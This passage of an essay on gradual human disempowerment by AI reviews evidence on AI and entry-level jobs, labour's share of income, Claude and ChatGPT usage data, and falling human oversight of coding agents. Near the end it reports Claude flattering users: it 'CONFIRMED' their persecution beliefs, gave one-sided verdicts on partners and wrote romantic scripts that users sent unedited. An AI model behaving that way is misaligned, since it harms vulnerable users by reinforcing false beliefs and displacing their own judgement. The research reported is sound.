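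One coauthor of the gradual disempowerment paper expected safe systems to perform much worse than unsafe ones. Competition would then lead people to hand decisions to misaligned AI even though they knew how to build aligned AI. This doesn't contradict Davidson's principle that people should hand over control only with strong evidence that the AI is aligned. But somebody has to judge that evidence, and a society that had stopped practising judgement would struggle to do so.

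The comparison with a ten-year-old also supports Davidson less than it seems to. Parents decide for a child partly so that she will learn to decide for herself, and the law gives her control when she grows up. An adult whose guardian never has to give control back is in a different position, even if the guardian is kind. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that the slave of a kind master is still unfree because the master could turn cruel at any time.

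People could get most of the benefits Davidson describes by letting AI make decisions while keeping the power to take those decisions back. Keeping that power slows them down somewhat if the AI is aligned, but it may save them if the AI isn't. The exception is a decision that is valuable because nobody can undo it. For example, Davidson suggests that rival countries might have to hand military power to AI to make promises that neither could break. For ordinary government, his argument supports using AI heavily but gives little reason to make its authority permanent.

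OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits would make AI easier to contest, but if Davidson is right about human judgement, they would also lead to worse decisions.

### A town with jobs and a town without them

Imagine a town where every adult has a job and follows AI advice on every decision. The baker asks what to bake, the nurse asks which patient to see first, and the town councillors ask how to vote. In a neighbouring town, nobody has a job because machines do all the paid work, and the residents live on the proceeds. They read the town budget, argue about it and vote. Last year they let an AI redesign the bus routes, disliked the result and changed the routes back.

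The employed town might do well on the definition by Sharma and colleagues, because nobody there is situationally disempowered if the advice is accurate and suits what each resident values. But the residents can't tell whether the advice still suits them, and no one is in the habit of contesting it. The workers would ask the AI whether to go on strike, even though a strike could halt the town.

Sharma and colleagues expect a milder version of this on the way to full automation. People will probably have to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI working alone. If those teams are more efficient but their work doesn't reflect human values, the economy could drift away from what people want, and people could lose agency while many of them still have jobs.

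The town without jobs suggests that having a job isn't necessary for agency either. Its residents form their own judgements, act on them and change course, which is all that agency requires. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that participants judged how much work an AI should do separately from who should hold authority over important decisions. They also valued taking part in some activities for its own sake, so the town's residents might miss working even if they kept all their power.

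Supporters of the replacement account can accept all this and reply that the jobless town may not last. Suppose the residents vote to change what the machines do, and the company that maintains them refuses. The residents can't strike, so they can only go to court and hope the government enforces the judgment. A commenter on Davidson's essay argued that even serious misalignment might not be catastrophic if people remained economically indispensable. Another agreed, adding that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large share of their citizens. But the Soviet government's policies starved millions of peasants in 1932 and 1933, even though it depended on them for grain.

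There is no clear historical example of the jobless town. Aristotle thought citizens needed leisure to take part in politics, but in the Greek cities he knew, slaves did much of the work, and the citizens also served as the army. A fifth-century BC Athenian critic of democracy conceded that the poor had some right to their power because they rowed the city's warships.

If the company's refusal stood, the residents would still know the facts, hold their own values and act on them by protesting. They would not count as situationally disempowered under Sharma and colleagues' definition, which allows that even a prisoner can be empowered within her constraints. The definition therefore doesn't cover the harm that the replacement account predicts. Sharma and colleagues recognise this difference, and describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural because it narrows the range of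 actions open to people.

To stay in control, the jobless town would need some other way to back up a refusal, such as owning the machines outright or being able to hire a different company to run them. The employed town might also lose its jobs, since workers who only pass on an AI's advice are easy to dismiss.

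## Evidence on jobs, wages and labour's share of income

By late 2026, AI had put few people out of work. American employers were hiring fewer young people for jobs that AI can do or speed up, and AI was probably one of the reasons. Workers' share of national income was at a record low, but it had started falling long before people used chatbots.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at the same American firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by *exposure*, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do or help with, and divided them into five groups. Highly exposed occupations include software development but not cleaning.

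Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations now have 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110 for every 100 employed at the start). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, although a general slump in those occupations should have hurt them too.

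Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mainly have AI complete tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising where people mostly work on tasks together with AI. Basic salaries changed at similar rates in exposed and unexposed jobs, though the records leave out bonuses and company shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

The main weakness of the ADP data is that ADP's customers are larger than the average American firm and their staff do more exposed work. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was only 2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP data. The 2-point gap could be due to chance. But in professional, information and financial services, both sources show a gap of more than 20 points. The decline looks real in these white-collar industries,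 but it would be a mistake to apply the 19% figure to the whole country.

### Why total employment has held up

Total employment at the ADP firms grew by about 6% over the same period, and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Young workers make up less than 10% of the sample, too few to change the total much. Of these young workers, 57% worked in the two most exposed groups. Losing 11% of those jobs reduced the age group's employment by about 6%, a loss of less than 0.6% of all jobs.

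Employers have also made the change by hiring less, without dismissing more people. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, while hiring in the two groups has diverged.

Suppose a ministry has 400 caseworkers. It recruits ten 22-year-olds a year, and each stays for forty years, so 40 of its staff are aged 22 to 25. If it cuts recruitment to eight a year, after four years it will have 32 staff in that age group, 20% fewer than before. Its total staff will have fallen by only 2%, to 392.

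This fits what economists call a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market, in which people with jobs are fairly secure but a first job is hard to find. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) appeared in December alongside news that weekly claims for unemployment benefit had dropped to their lowest in decades. A wave of layoffs would show up in those claims, but they are a poor measure of how many graduates are still looking for a first job.

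### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Around the same time, technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back. Both changes would have hurt young applicants even without chatbots.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations after adjusting for other differences between them. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

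| Adjusting for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), by the same researchers, argues that interest rates affect employment overall but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. However, its measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss the effect on office work.

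Over-hiring explains part of the decline. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise and had occurred by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The other 17 came afterwards. The decline also appears when technology firms are excluded. But employment in exposed jobs was already falling relative to other jobs before ChatGPT, and whatever was causing that may have continued.

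Adjusting for education changes the results most, but the reason is unclear. School closures may have left recent graduates less prepared, which would hurt them most in jobs exposed to AI because those jobs usually require a degree. Or AI may be good at what people learn at college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. Graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth, so the data can't easily separate these explanations.

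Studies disagree on how much remote work explains the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler's *The Broken Ladder* (2026) used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounts for much of the link. Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied this method as closely as they could with payroll data and found that the link with AI remained.

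AI has probably caused some of the decline, because none of the rival explanations predicts that young people would lose the most where users hand whole tasks to AI. But AI could account for well under half of the decline.

### Danish firms with and without chatbots

Exposure measures what AI could do in a job. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked who was using it. Working with Statistics Denmark, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after chatbots arrived.

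By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, the two groups' earnings and hours had changed by almost the same amount. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2%, and the same was true of daily users. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other work. Some also had new tasks, such as checking the AI's output.

Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark too. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut junior jobs more than those that didn't, which counts against the view that firms adopt AI and then stop recruiting.

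A comparison between adopters and non-adopters can still miss an effect on both. An accountancy firm without chatbots might stop taking trainees because it expects to use AI next year, or because its clients now use AI to do simple tasks themselves. The Danish records also end in 2024, when most workers were using chatbots to draft text and answer questions. AI agents that can finish a day's work alone came later, so the study provides strong evidence about early chatbots but very little about the systems of late 2026.

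### The whole American labour market

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, uses the government's monthly household survey to track the *occupational mix*, the share of workers in each occupation. It compares changes since ChatGPT's release with those in earlier periods, such as the spread of the internet. *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, a Brookings article on this research, reported that the labour market was broadly stable 33 months after the release, and that jobs at the greatest risk of automation had not shrunk. The data run only to mid-2025, and the measure would not detect changes in who does each job. If every bank hired experienced analysts instead of trainees, for example, the share of analysts would stay the same.

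Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the same household survey up to August 2026. They chose the summer because many new graduates look for work then. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. Fairlie and Wu did find some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations suited to remote work.

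This contradicts the ADP results less than it seems to. A graduate who hoped to be a programmer and now works in a bar counts as employed. The survey is also small once researchers divide it by age and occupation, so it could miss a moderate effect.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025, since updated) found a clearer pattern by looking at how much each occupation's exposure had grown as AI improved. From the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 9% in the quarter of occupations where exposure grew most, and rose by 3% in the quarter where it grew least. Among young workers without a bachelor's degree, the fall was about 15%. Disrupted college years can't explain a decline among people who didn't finish college. The comparison may exaggerate the fall, though, because it starts soon after the pandemic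 hiring boom.

Bengio and colleagues cite similar evidence from a study in Britain, in which firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, especially for junior positions.

### Freelancers, layoffs and pay

Clients can drop freelancers faster than employers can change their workforces, so freelance markets should react to AI early. Bengio and colleagues report that four months after ChatGPT's release, the number of writing jobs on one online platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Other research found a sharp fall in demand for freelance skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation, while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%. These studies measure the immediate response, but a platform's records don't show whether the writers found other clients or gave up writing.

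Employers increasingly mention AI when they announce layoffs. According to AllMind's *Labor share of income hits record low as corporate profits soar*, which summarises a World Socialist Web Site article, companies announced 300,749 job cuts in the first four months of 2026 and blamed 49,135 of them, about one in six, on AI. But American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, so the cuts blamed on AI were equal to less than 1% of all layoffs and dismissals over four months. Companies also have a motive to exaggerate AI's role, because investors would rather hear that a firm is modernising than that it hired too many people or is losing customers.

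Data on unemployment claims do not rely on companies' explanations. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) tracks these claims with the state's employment department. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe its results as suggestive evidence that layoffs have been more common among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. If so, employers, at least in California, may be laying off workers as well as hiring fewer.

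The most worrying findings on pay come from the investment firm Apollo Global Management. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. After 2023, real wage growth declined by 6.7% in occupations that used AI heavily, with no detectable loss of jobs. The decline was 24.3% for service workers, while top earners saw no significant change. Edlich and Slok estimate that the overall decline costs 5.8 million workers $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each.

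It would be surprising if AI had hurt service workers' pay the most, since their jobs often involve physical work or dealing with customers in person. Low-paid workers' wages grew unusually fast during the labour shortages of 2021 and 2022, and a return to normal growth could be mistaken for an effect of AI. The Danish study found no effect on pay, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that basic salaries followed similar trends in exposed and unexposed jobs. The Apollo estimate therefore needs support from other data before anyone relies on it.

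### Less than half of national income

Employees' wages and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. International Business Times reported that 2026 is on track to be the first year below 50% since records began in 1929. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labour share at 52.7% for the same quarter, the lowest since its series began in 1947. The figures differ mainly because the bureau's figure covers only nonfarm businesses and counts part of self-employed people's earnings as labour income.

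Labour's share of income can fall while pay rises. Inflation-adjusted hourly compensation rose by 0.7% over the year, while profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose by 18.7%.

The decline is also older than generative AI. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a November speech in which Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said that labour's share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. S&P Global (2026) notes that economists often blame globalisation and the growing market power of very large companies. A company with few competitors can raise its prices and keep the extra profit, which lowers labour's share even if machines have not replaced any workers.

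Labour's share of income also moves with the business cycle. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Audoly, Guerin and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that the fall since the pandemic followed a similar pattern to earlier periods.

Tariffs also distort the figure for labour's share of income. Suppose workers receive $55 of every $100 of income, and a new tariff adds $2 to prices. The $2 goes to the government but counts as part of the value of output, so labour's share drops to 53.9% even though employers pay workers the same amount. Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, argued in mid-2026 that labour's share, correctly measured, had not fallen since ChatGPT's release. He acknowledged that the economy-wide figure might hide early effects in vulnerable industries.

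Large-scale replacement should raise productivity, because companies would produce more with fewer hours of human work. In November, the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reported growth in output per hour over the year to the third quarter of 2026. In December, the bureau revised that growth from 2.1% to 2.4%, with output up 2.6% and hours worked up 0.2%. Productivity has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since 1947.

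AI may have contributed little even to this ordinary growth. Hiring Lab described the gains in early 2026 as a recovery from the slump that followed the hiring surge of 2022, when firms added staff faster than output. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, similarly said that the surprising productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). Productivity growth jumped to an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, but one quarter is too little to establish a trend.

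### When could AI do most work?

Humlum and Vestergaard contrast two very different forecasts from 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Amodei's forecast runs to 2030. Junior hiring has fallen, which is the direction he predicted, but the fall is still far smaller than his forecast.

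The ministry could close its office long before AI can do most work, because the ministry needs only a system that can assess claims. Employers could also keep workers after AI can do their jobs, since laws may require a human to decide and some customers will insist on dealing with a person.

### How an office could empty without dismissals

Employment data can test whether employers use AI in place of people, which is the first step of the replacement account. They probably do in some entry-level jobs. The account's central claim concerns AI that is more capable and much more widely used than today's, so stable wages and employment now are weak evidence against it. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages keep rising until machines can do most tasks.

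The American economy also still depends heavily on workers. Labour's share of income is about 50%, compared with 0.5% in the earlier example based on Restrepo's work, and a general strike would still bring the country to a halt.

Better evidence would be what happens to the young people whom employers aren't hiring. If they find other jobs at similar pay, AI will look more like the tractor. So far, growth in less exposed occupations at the ADP firms has made up for most of the loss, but total employment of 22–25-year-olds still fell by 1.9%, while employment grew in every older age group.

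A fall in hiring also matters for Jedlička's objection that people would organise against a harmful change. If four of the forty caseworkers leave each year and the ministry replaces none of them, the office will be empty in ten years without any dismissals to protest against. Applicants lose most, but they have never met and can't tell whether AI is the reason they weren't hired. The caseworkers who stay keep their pay and union, but each year they have fewer colleagues to strike with.

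## Evidence from records of how people use AI

Payroll data can show that a caseworker still has her job, but not whether she still decides anything. AI companies can learn more about this from their records of what people ask AI to do and how they respond to the results. Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's records of how people use Claude, so it describes one company's customers and relies on that company's own analysis.

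### Are people handing over more of their work?

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on what people use Claude for. Claude reads anonymised conversations and sorts them into five patterns. Two count as automation, in which the user hands over a whole task ("translate this document") or keeps sending the result back with corrections. The other three count as augmentation, in which the user develops work with Claude, asks it to check their own work, or asks it to explain something.

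The balance between automation and augmentation on Claude.ai, the consumer service, has moved back and forth without a clear trend. Automation made up 43% of conversations in the first report, in February 2025, and 49% that August, just above augmentation. Anthropic's *Economic primitives* (2026) found that by November automation had fallen to 45%, against 52% for augmentation. Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026) found that augmentation had grown slightly again by February 2026.

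Businesses delegate more. Many of them connect their own software to Claude through an API, with nobody typing into a chat window. Anthropic's September 2025 report classified 77% of this use as automation. The share had fallen sharply by February 2026, but the mix of work had also changed. Much of the traffic now came from Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It splits each job into many small requests, which the index counts as separate tasks.

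Automation can also grow overall while its share falls in both places. Coding has been moving from chat, where people automate less, to the API, where they automate more. With invented numbers:

| | Tasks in chat | Share automated | Tasks through the API | Share automated | Automated overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 800 | 50% | 200 | 77% | 55.4% |
| After | 500 | 45% | 500 | 70% | 57.5% |

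The product people use affects how much they delegate. In Anthropic's June 2026 report, the newest in the series, people who wrote a blog post in chat or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, typically exchanged 13 rounds of messages with Claude. People who wrote one in Claude Code typically gave a single instruction. Claude Code users chose more powerful models, but they gave Claude more autonomy even among conversations that used the same model.

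### Why an automated task is not a lost job

The index records how a user and Claude divided a task, but not whether anyone used to be paid for that task or what happened to them. In February 2026, 42% of Claude.ai conversations were about personal matters, so a large part of the data isn't about paid work. Some of the work is also new. In an earlier survey, Anthropic's staff reported that 27% of the work they did with Claude was on tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done.

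Augmentation can lead to job losses. Suppose forty caseworkers discuss each file with an AI, make every decision themselves, and process 60% more claims. Every conversation counts as augmentation, but if the number of claims stays the same, the ministry needs only twenty-five caseworkers. The reverse happens in the rubber-stamp office.

The distinction is still relevant to hiring, since young people's employment in the ADP data fell most where users mainly automate. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. A high automation share may therefore be an early sign of fewer vacancies, though nobody can convert it into a number of jobs.

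Anthropic's June report linked survey responses from about 9,700 regular users to their conversations. Those who automated more were more optimistic about what AI would do to their pay, job security and sense of meaning at work over the next year. 10% of respondents thought they were likely to lose their own jobs, but more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%.

The survey also provides some evidence about deskilling. In it, 68% of respondents said they learned more with AI, and heavy delegators said so about as often as everyone else. These answers are reassuring about how people feel, but someone who always works with AI has little opportunity to notice what she can no longer do without it. Anthropic acknowledges that the answers don't rule out a loss of skill. The sample is also unusual, since 30% of respondents work in computing or mathematics and only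 12% are women.

### What people ask ChatGPT for

OpenAI's comparable study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, covers a much larger service. By July 2025, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, who sent roughly 2.5 billion messages a day. The researchers used AI to classify a sample of messages from consumer accounts, excluding company accounts and the API.

"How People Use ChatGPT" sorts messages by what the user wanted. About 49% were "asking" for information or advice, 40% were "doing" (requesting a finished product such as an email or some code), and 11% were "expressing", with no clear request. "Doing", the closest match to automation, made up 56% of work-related messages. But "asking" had grown faster than "doing" over the previous year. In both companies' data, consumers were not steadily moving from seeking help to handing over whole tasks.

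The categories "doing" and "asking" don't correspond exactly to labour replacement and loss of agency, because a request for advice can give away more control than a request for a document. For example, a manager gives away more control by asking ChatGPT whom to dismiss, which counts as "asking", than by having it fix the grammar in a letter of dismissal, which counts as "doing".

Work also accounts for a shrinking share of ChatGPT use. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, but that is nearly 50 million messages a day. Employment statistics would not measure any effect these conversations have on people's judgement.

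### Do experienced users check less?

People appear to delegate less the longer they use Claude.ai, which is the opposite of what we would expect if convenience led to dependence. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to hand over a whole task, and more likely to refine the work with Claude. Their success rate was also about four percentage points higher after Anthropic adjusted for the task, model, country and type of use. However, many early users were programmers, and people who got little out of Claude had probably stopped using it before six months.

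With agents, experienced users do delegate more. When Anthropic studied Claude Code in early 2026, the tool asked permission before it ran a command or changed a file, unless the user had switched these requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let it do everything without asking in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it about 750 times, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn is the work Claude does between one message from the user and the next.)

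Anthropic interprets the data as showing that people shift from approving each step to watching for trouble and stepping in. This is plausible, and it is how most managers treat an employee they trust. But a new user who approves every step can prevent a mistake by saying no, so she has less need to interrupt. If experienced users' turns also contain twice as many actions, then experienced users interrupt no more often per action than beginners do. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Some of them may have turned off step-by-step approval only because it annoyed them.

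Users' approval of an AI's actions may not show that they reviewed them. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 93% of permission requests and describes "approval fatigue", when people stop paying attention to what they approve. *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August and that people often clicked too quickly to have reviewed anything. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since the approved commands may all have been fine. To tell whether people were checking, we would need to know whether the 3% they refused were the dangerous ones.

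Since 14 August 2026, Claude Code on individual and team plans has by default let an automatic classifier decide which actions are safe, instead of asking users to approve them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* presents this as a way to catch more dangerous commands. That may well be true, because boredom doesn't affect a classifier. The change also shows how the last step of the dependence account can happen openly and for good reasons. People rarely used their power to refuse actions, so Anthropic made the product work without it, though users can still switch back to approving each action.

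Users still exercise some judgement. When Claude presents a plan before starting work, they reject it 39% of the time, thirteen times as often as they reject a single command. A programmer knows what she wants the program to do, even if she has no opinion about which folder to search.

### Who decides what the program should do

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude listed the important decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of decisions about how to carry out the plan.

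This looks more like an architect working with a builder than like the rubber-stamp office. The planning figure may overstate people's control, though, because Claude can influence decisions that users formally make. In a randomised trial, Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) found that professional analysts chose the option their AI agent favoured 86% of the time.

People who knew more about their task got more out of Claude. Claude typically took 12 actions in response to an expert's instruction and 5 in response to a novice's. Sessions with novices met the study's strictest test of success 15% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for users at intermediate level or above. When something went wrong, novices gave up in 19% of sessions and other users in 5–7%. Skill still matters a great deal when an agent does most of the work, and the people who delegate the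 most are often the most skilled.

The comparison is partly circular, because Claude judged expertise from signs such as how precisely people wrote their instructions, and precise instructions would help an agent whoever wrote them. It also covers too short a period to show where the next experts will come from, and today's experts mostly learned their subjects before agents existed. Anthropic also left out sessions in which software runs Claude without a person, which make up a substantial share of Claude Code's use.

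### Engineers who write little of the code

In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code. Live in the Future's *Claude Writes 80% of Anthropic's Code* reports that AI now writes more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's shared codebase, and that each engineer ships eight times as much code per quarter as two years earlier. Some claims of this kind turn out to be narrower than they first sound. According to The State of AI, Dario Amodei once said the share had reached 90% at Anthropic, then moments later limited the claim to some teams. The increase in code also overstates the increase in useful software, since AI makes it easy to write code that nobody needs.

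Anthropic's engineers have kept their jobs. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese summary of Anthropic's study of its own workforce, reports that the company's staff tripled in a year and that it is still adding technical jobs. But the junior share of new technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and the junior share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. If technical staff also tripled, a team of 100 with 21 juniors became a team of 300 with 42, so Anthropic may have more junior engineers than before. A company with the same fall in its junior share of technical staff but no growth would have a third fewer junior engineers.

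Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the company wants more people with long experience because their intuition has become more valuable (quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*). About a third of its machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

The engineers who remain spend much of their time managing agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, the agents employees direct were working six hours for every hour employees worked. An engineer or researcher would need 424 hours to read what their agents write in a week, and Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that a week has only 168 hours. Someone who spent forty hours a week just reading could read about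 9% of it.

People don't need to read all of it, and automatic tests catch some mistakes, but someone has to choose which 9% to read. Employees increasingly build tools to monitor their agents, or have one agent review another's work. Christiano expected people to rely on AI in roughly this way to tell them whether AI is doing what they want.

For now, the shortage of attention also gives engineers some leverage. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents waiting for a person to respond account for 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic. If the engineers walked out, much of the agents' work would soon stop. The replacement account expects AI to end this kind of dependence on people, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to reduce the waiting.

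### Sorting 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma and colleagues, examines what people hand over to AI in their private lives, using about 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors, Duvenaud and Douglas, also co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, and the other two worked at Anthropic.

To protect users' privacy, AI models did the reading:

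1. A small, cheap model removed conversations with little chance of disempowering anyone, such as purely technical requests, and those in which the user had harmful intentions.
2. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of three dangers: distorted beliefs, distorted value judgements and distorted actions.
3. Where it found a moderate or severe danger, it looked for signs that the harm had happened.
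4. It then wrote summaries of what the user and Claude had done, and software grouped similar conversations so that researchers could study the patterns without reading any individual's messages.

Opus 4.5 also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: whether the user was vulnerable, was emotionally attached to Claude, treated it as an authority or couldn't manage without it.

The researchers checked the ratings against those of human reviewers. More than 95% fell within one level of the human rating, and the first model kept almost 90% of the conversations it should have. The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because, on a four-level scale, a conversation that a person rates as moderate counts as a match if the model rates it mild, moderate or severe.

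A small error rate can greatly distort an estimate of something rare. Opus 4.5 rated 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million, as having severe potential for distorted beliefs. If it wrongly gave that rating to one in 3,000 harmless conversations, about 500 of the 1,140 would be false alarms. Sharma and colleagues say that their figures give a broad picture and are not precise estimates.

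### Scripts, verdicts and confirmations

In conversations with severe potential for distorted beliefs, Claude typically agreed with something the user already suspected and rarely invented claims outright. When users thought that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, Claude told them they were right, using words such as "CONFIRMED". Most of these conversations escalated, as users took each confirmation as evidence for a larger theory.

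Distorted value judgements were mostly about other people. Users asked who was right in a quarrel or whether a partner was manipulative, and Claude gave a verdict, sometimes based on only one side of the story. Users rarely disputed these verdicts.

The danger to people's control over their own actions came mainly from complete scripts. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages for users across 50 to 100 or more exchanges. It included emojis and gave instructions such as waiting three or four hours before replying. The users sent the messages with little or no change and came back to ask what to say next.

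Anthropic stresses in its own summary of the study that people asked for the verdicts and scripts and usually accepted them without argument, and so gave up their judgement voluntarily. This fits the dependence account, and it means that a less flattering AI would solve only part of the problem.

Of the study's measures, reliance is the closest to what the dependence account means by dependence. About one conversation in 2,500 showed severe reliance, with users saying that they couldn't get through the day without Claude. One group asked it things like whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance involved people who had nobody else to turn to, or who had rejected the help they had. Some of them may have been in serious trouble before they used AI, and Claude may have been better than no help.

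### Relationships and software

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user. The figure was roughly 5% for health and for society and culture, and under 1% for software development, which was the most common subject.

The low figure for software is partly a result of the method. The first model filtered out purely technical conversations, and the rating scale counts help with technical tasks as harmless. A programmer who lets Claude make every decision and gradually forgets how to program would get the lowest rating, so the study can't show that delegating to AI at work is safe.

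The 8% figure for relationships is hard to interpret because nobody has run the same classifier on conversations between friends. Regularly asking "what should I do?" about important decisions is enough for a moderate rating, and many people ask their friends the same thing. A loyal friend who has heard only one side may well call the other person a narcissist. Unlike a friend, an AI is available at any hour and can discuss the subject indefinitely, which could make its advice, good or bad, more influential.

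### How often potential became harm

These ratings cover only potential harm. Sharma and colleagues counted actual harm only where the conversation contained some sign of it, such as a user who had acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message. These are approximate numbers for the whole sample:

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Moderate or severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
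|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1,140 | 7,200 | 720 |
| Value judgements | 710 | 7,900 | None found |
| Actions | 250 | 13,200 | 270 |

Signs of harm appeared in about one in ten of the conversations that could have distorted someone's beliefs, and one in fifty of those that could have distorted their actions. Some people ended relationships or confronted people they believed were conspirators. Others immediately regretted sending messages that Claude had written.

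The true number of harmed users could be much higher. Someone who regrets sending a message has little reason to go back and tell Claude, and most of those who acted on false beliefs still held them. But some apparent victims may have been right about their partners, since Opus 4.5 could only judge what was plausible from the conversation.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs. This assumes that the service's AI resembles Claude and that its users resemble Claude's users. The rate might be higher on a companion app designed to keep people talking and lower on a service that people use mostly for homework. The researchers published their instructions to the classifier so that other companies could make the same measurements.

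### Do users prefer it?

Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifier to more than 500,000 Claude.ai conversations in which users had given an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher proportion of thumbs up than average. The proportion was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own, but it remained above average when users had come to believe something false.

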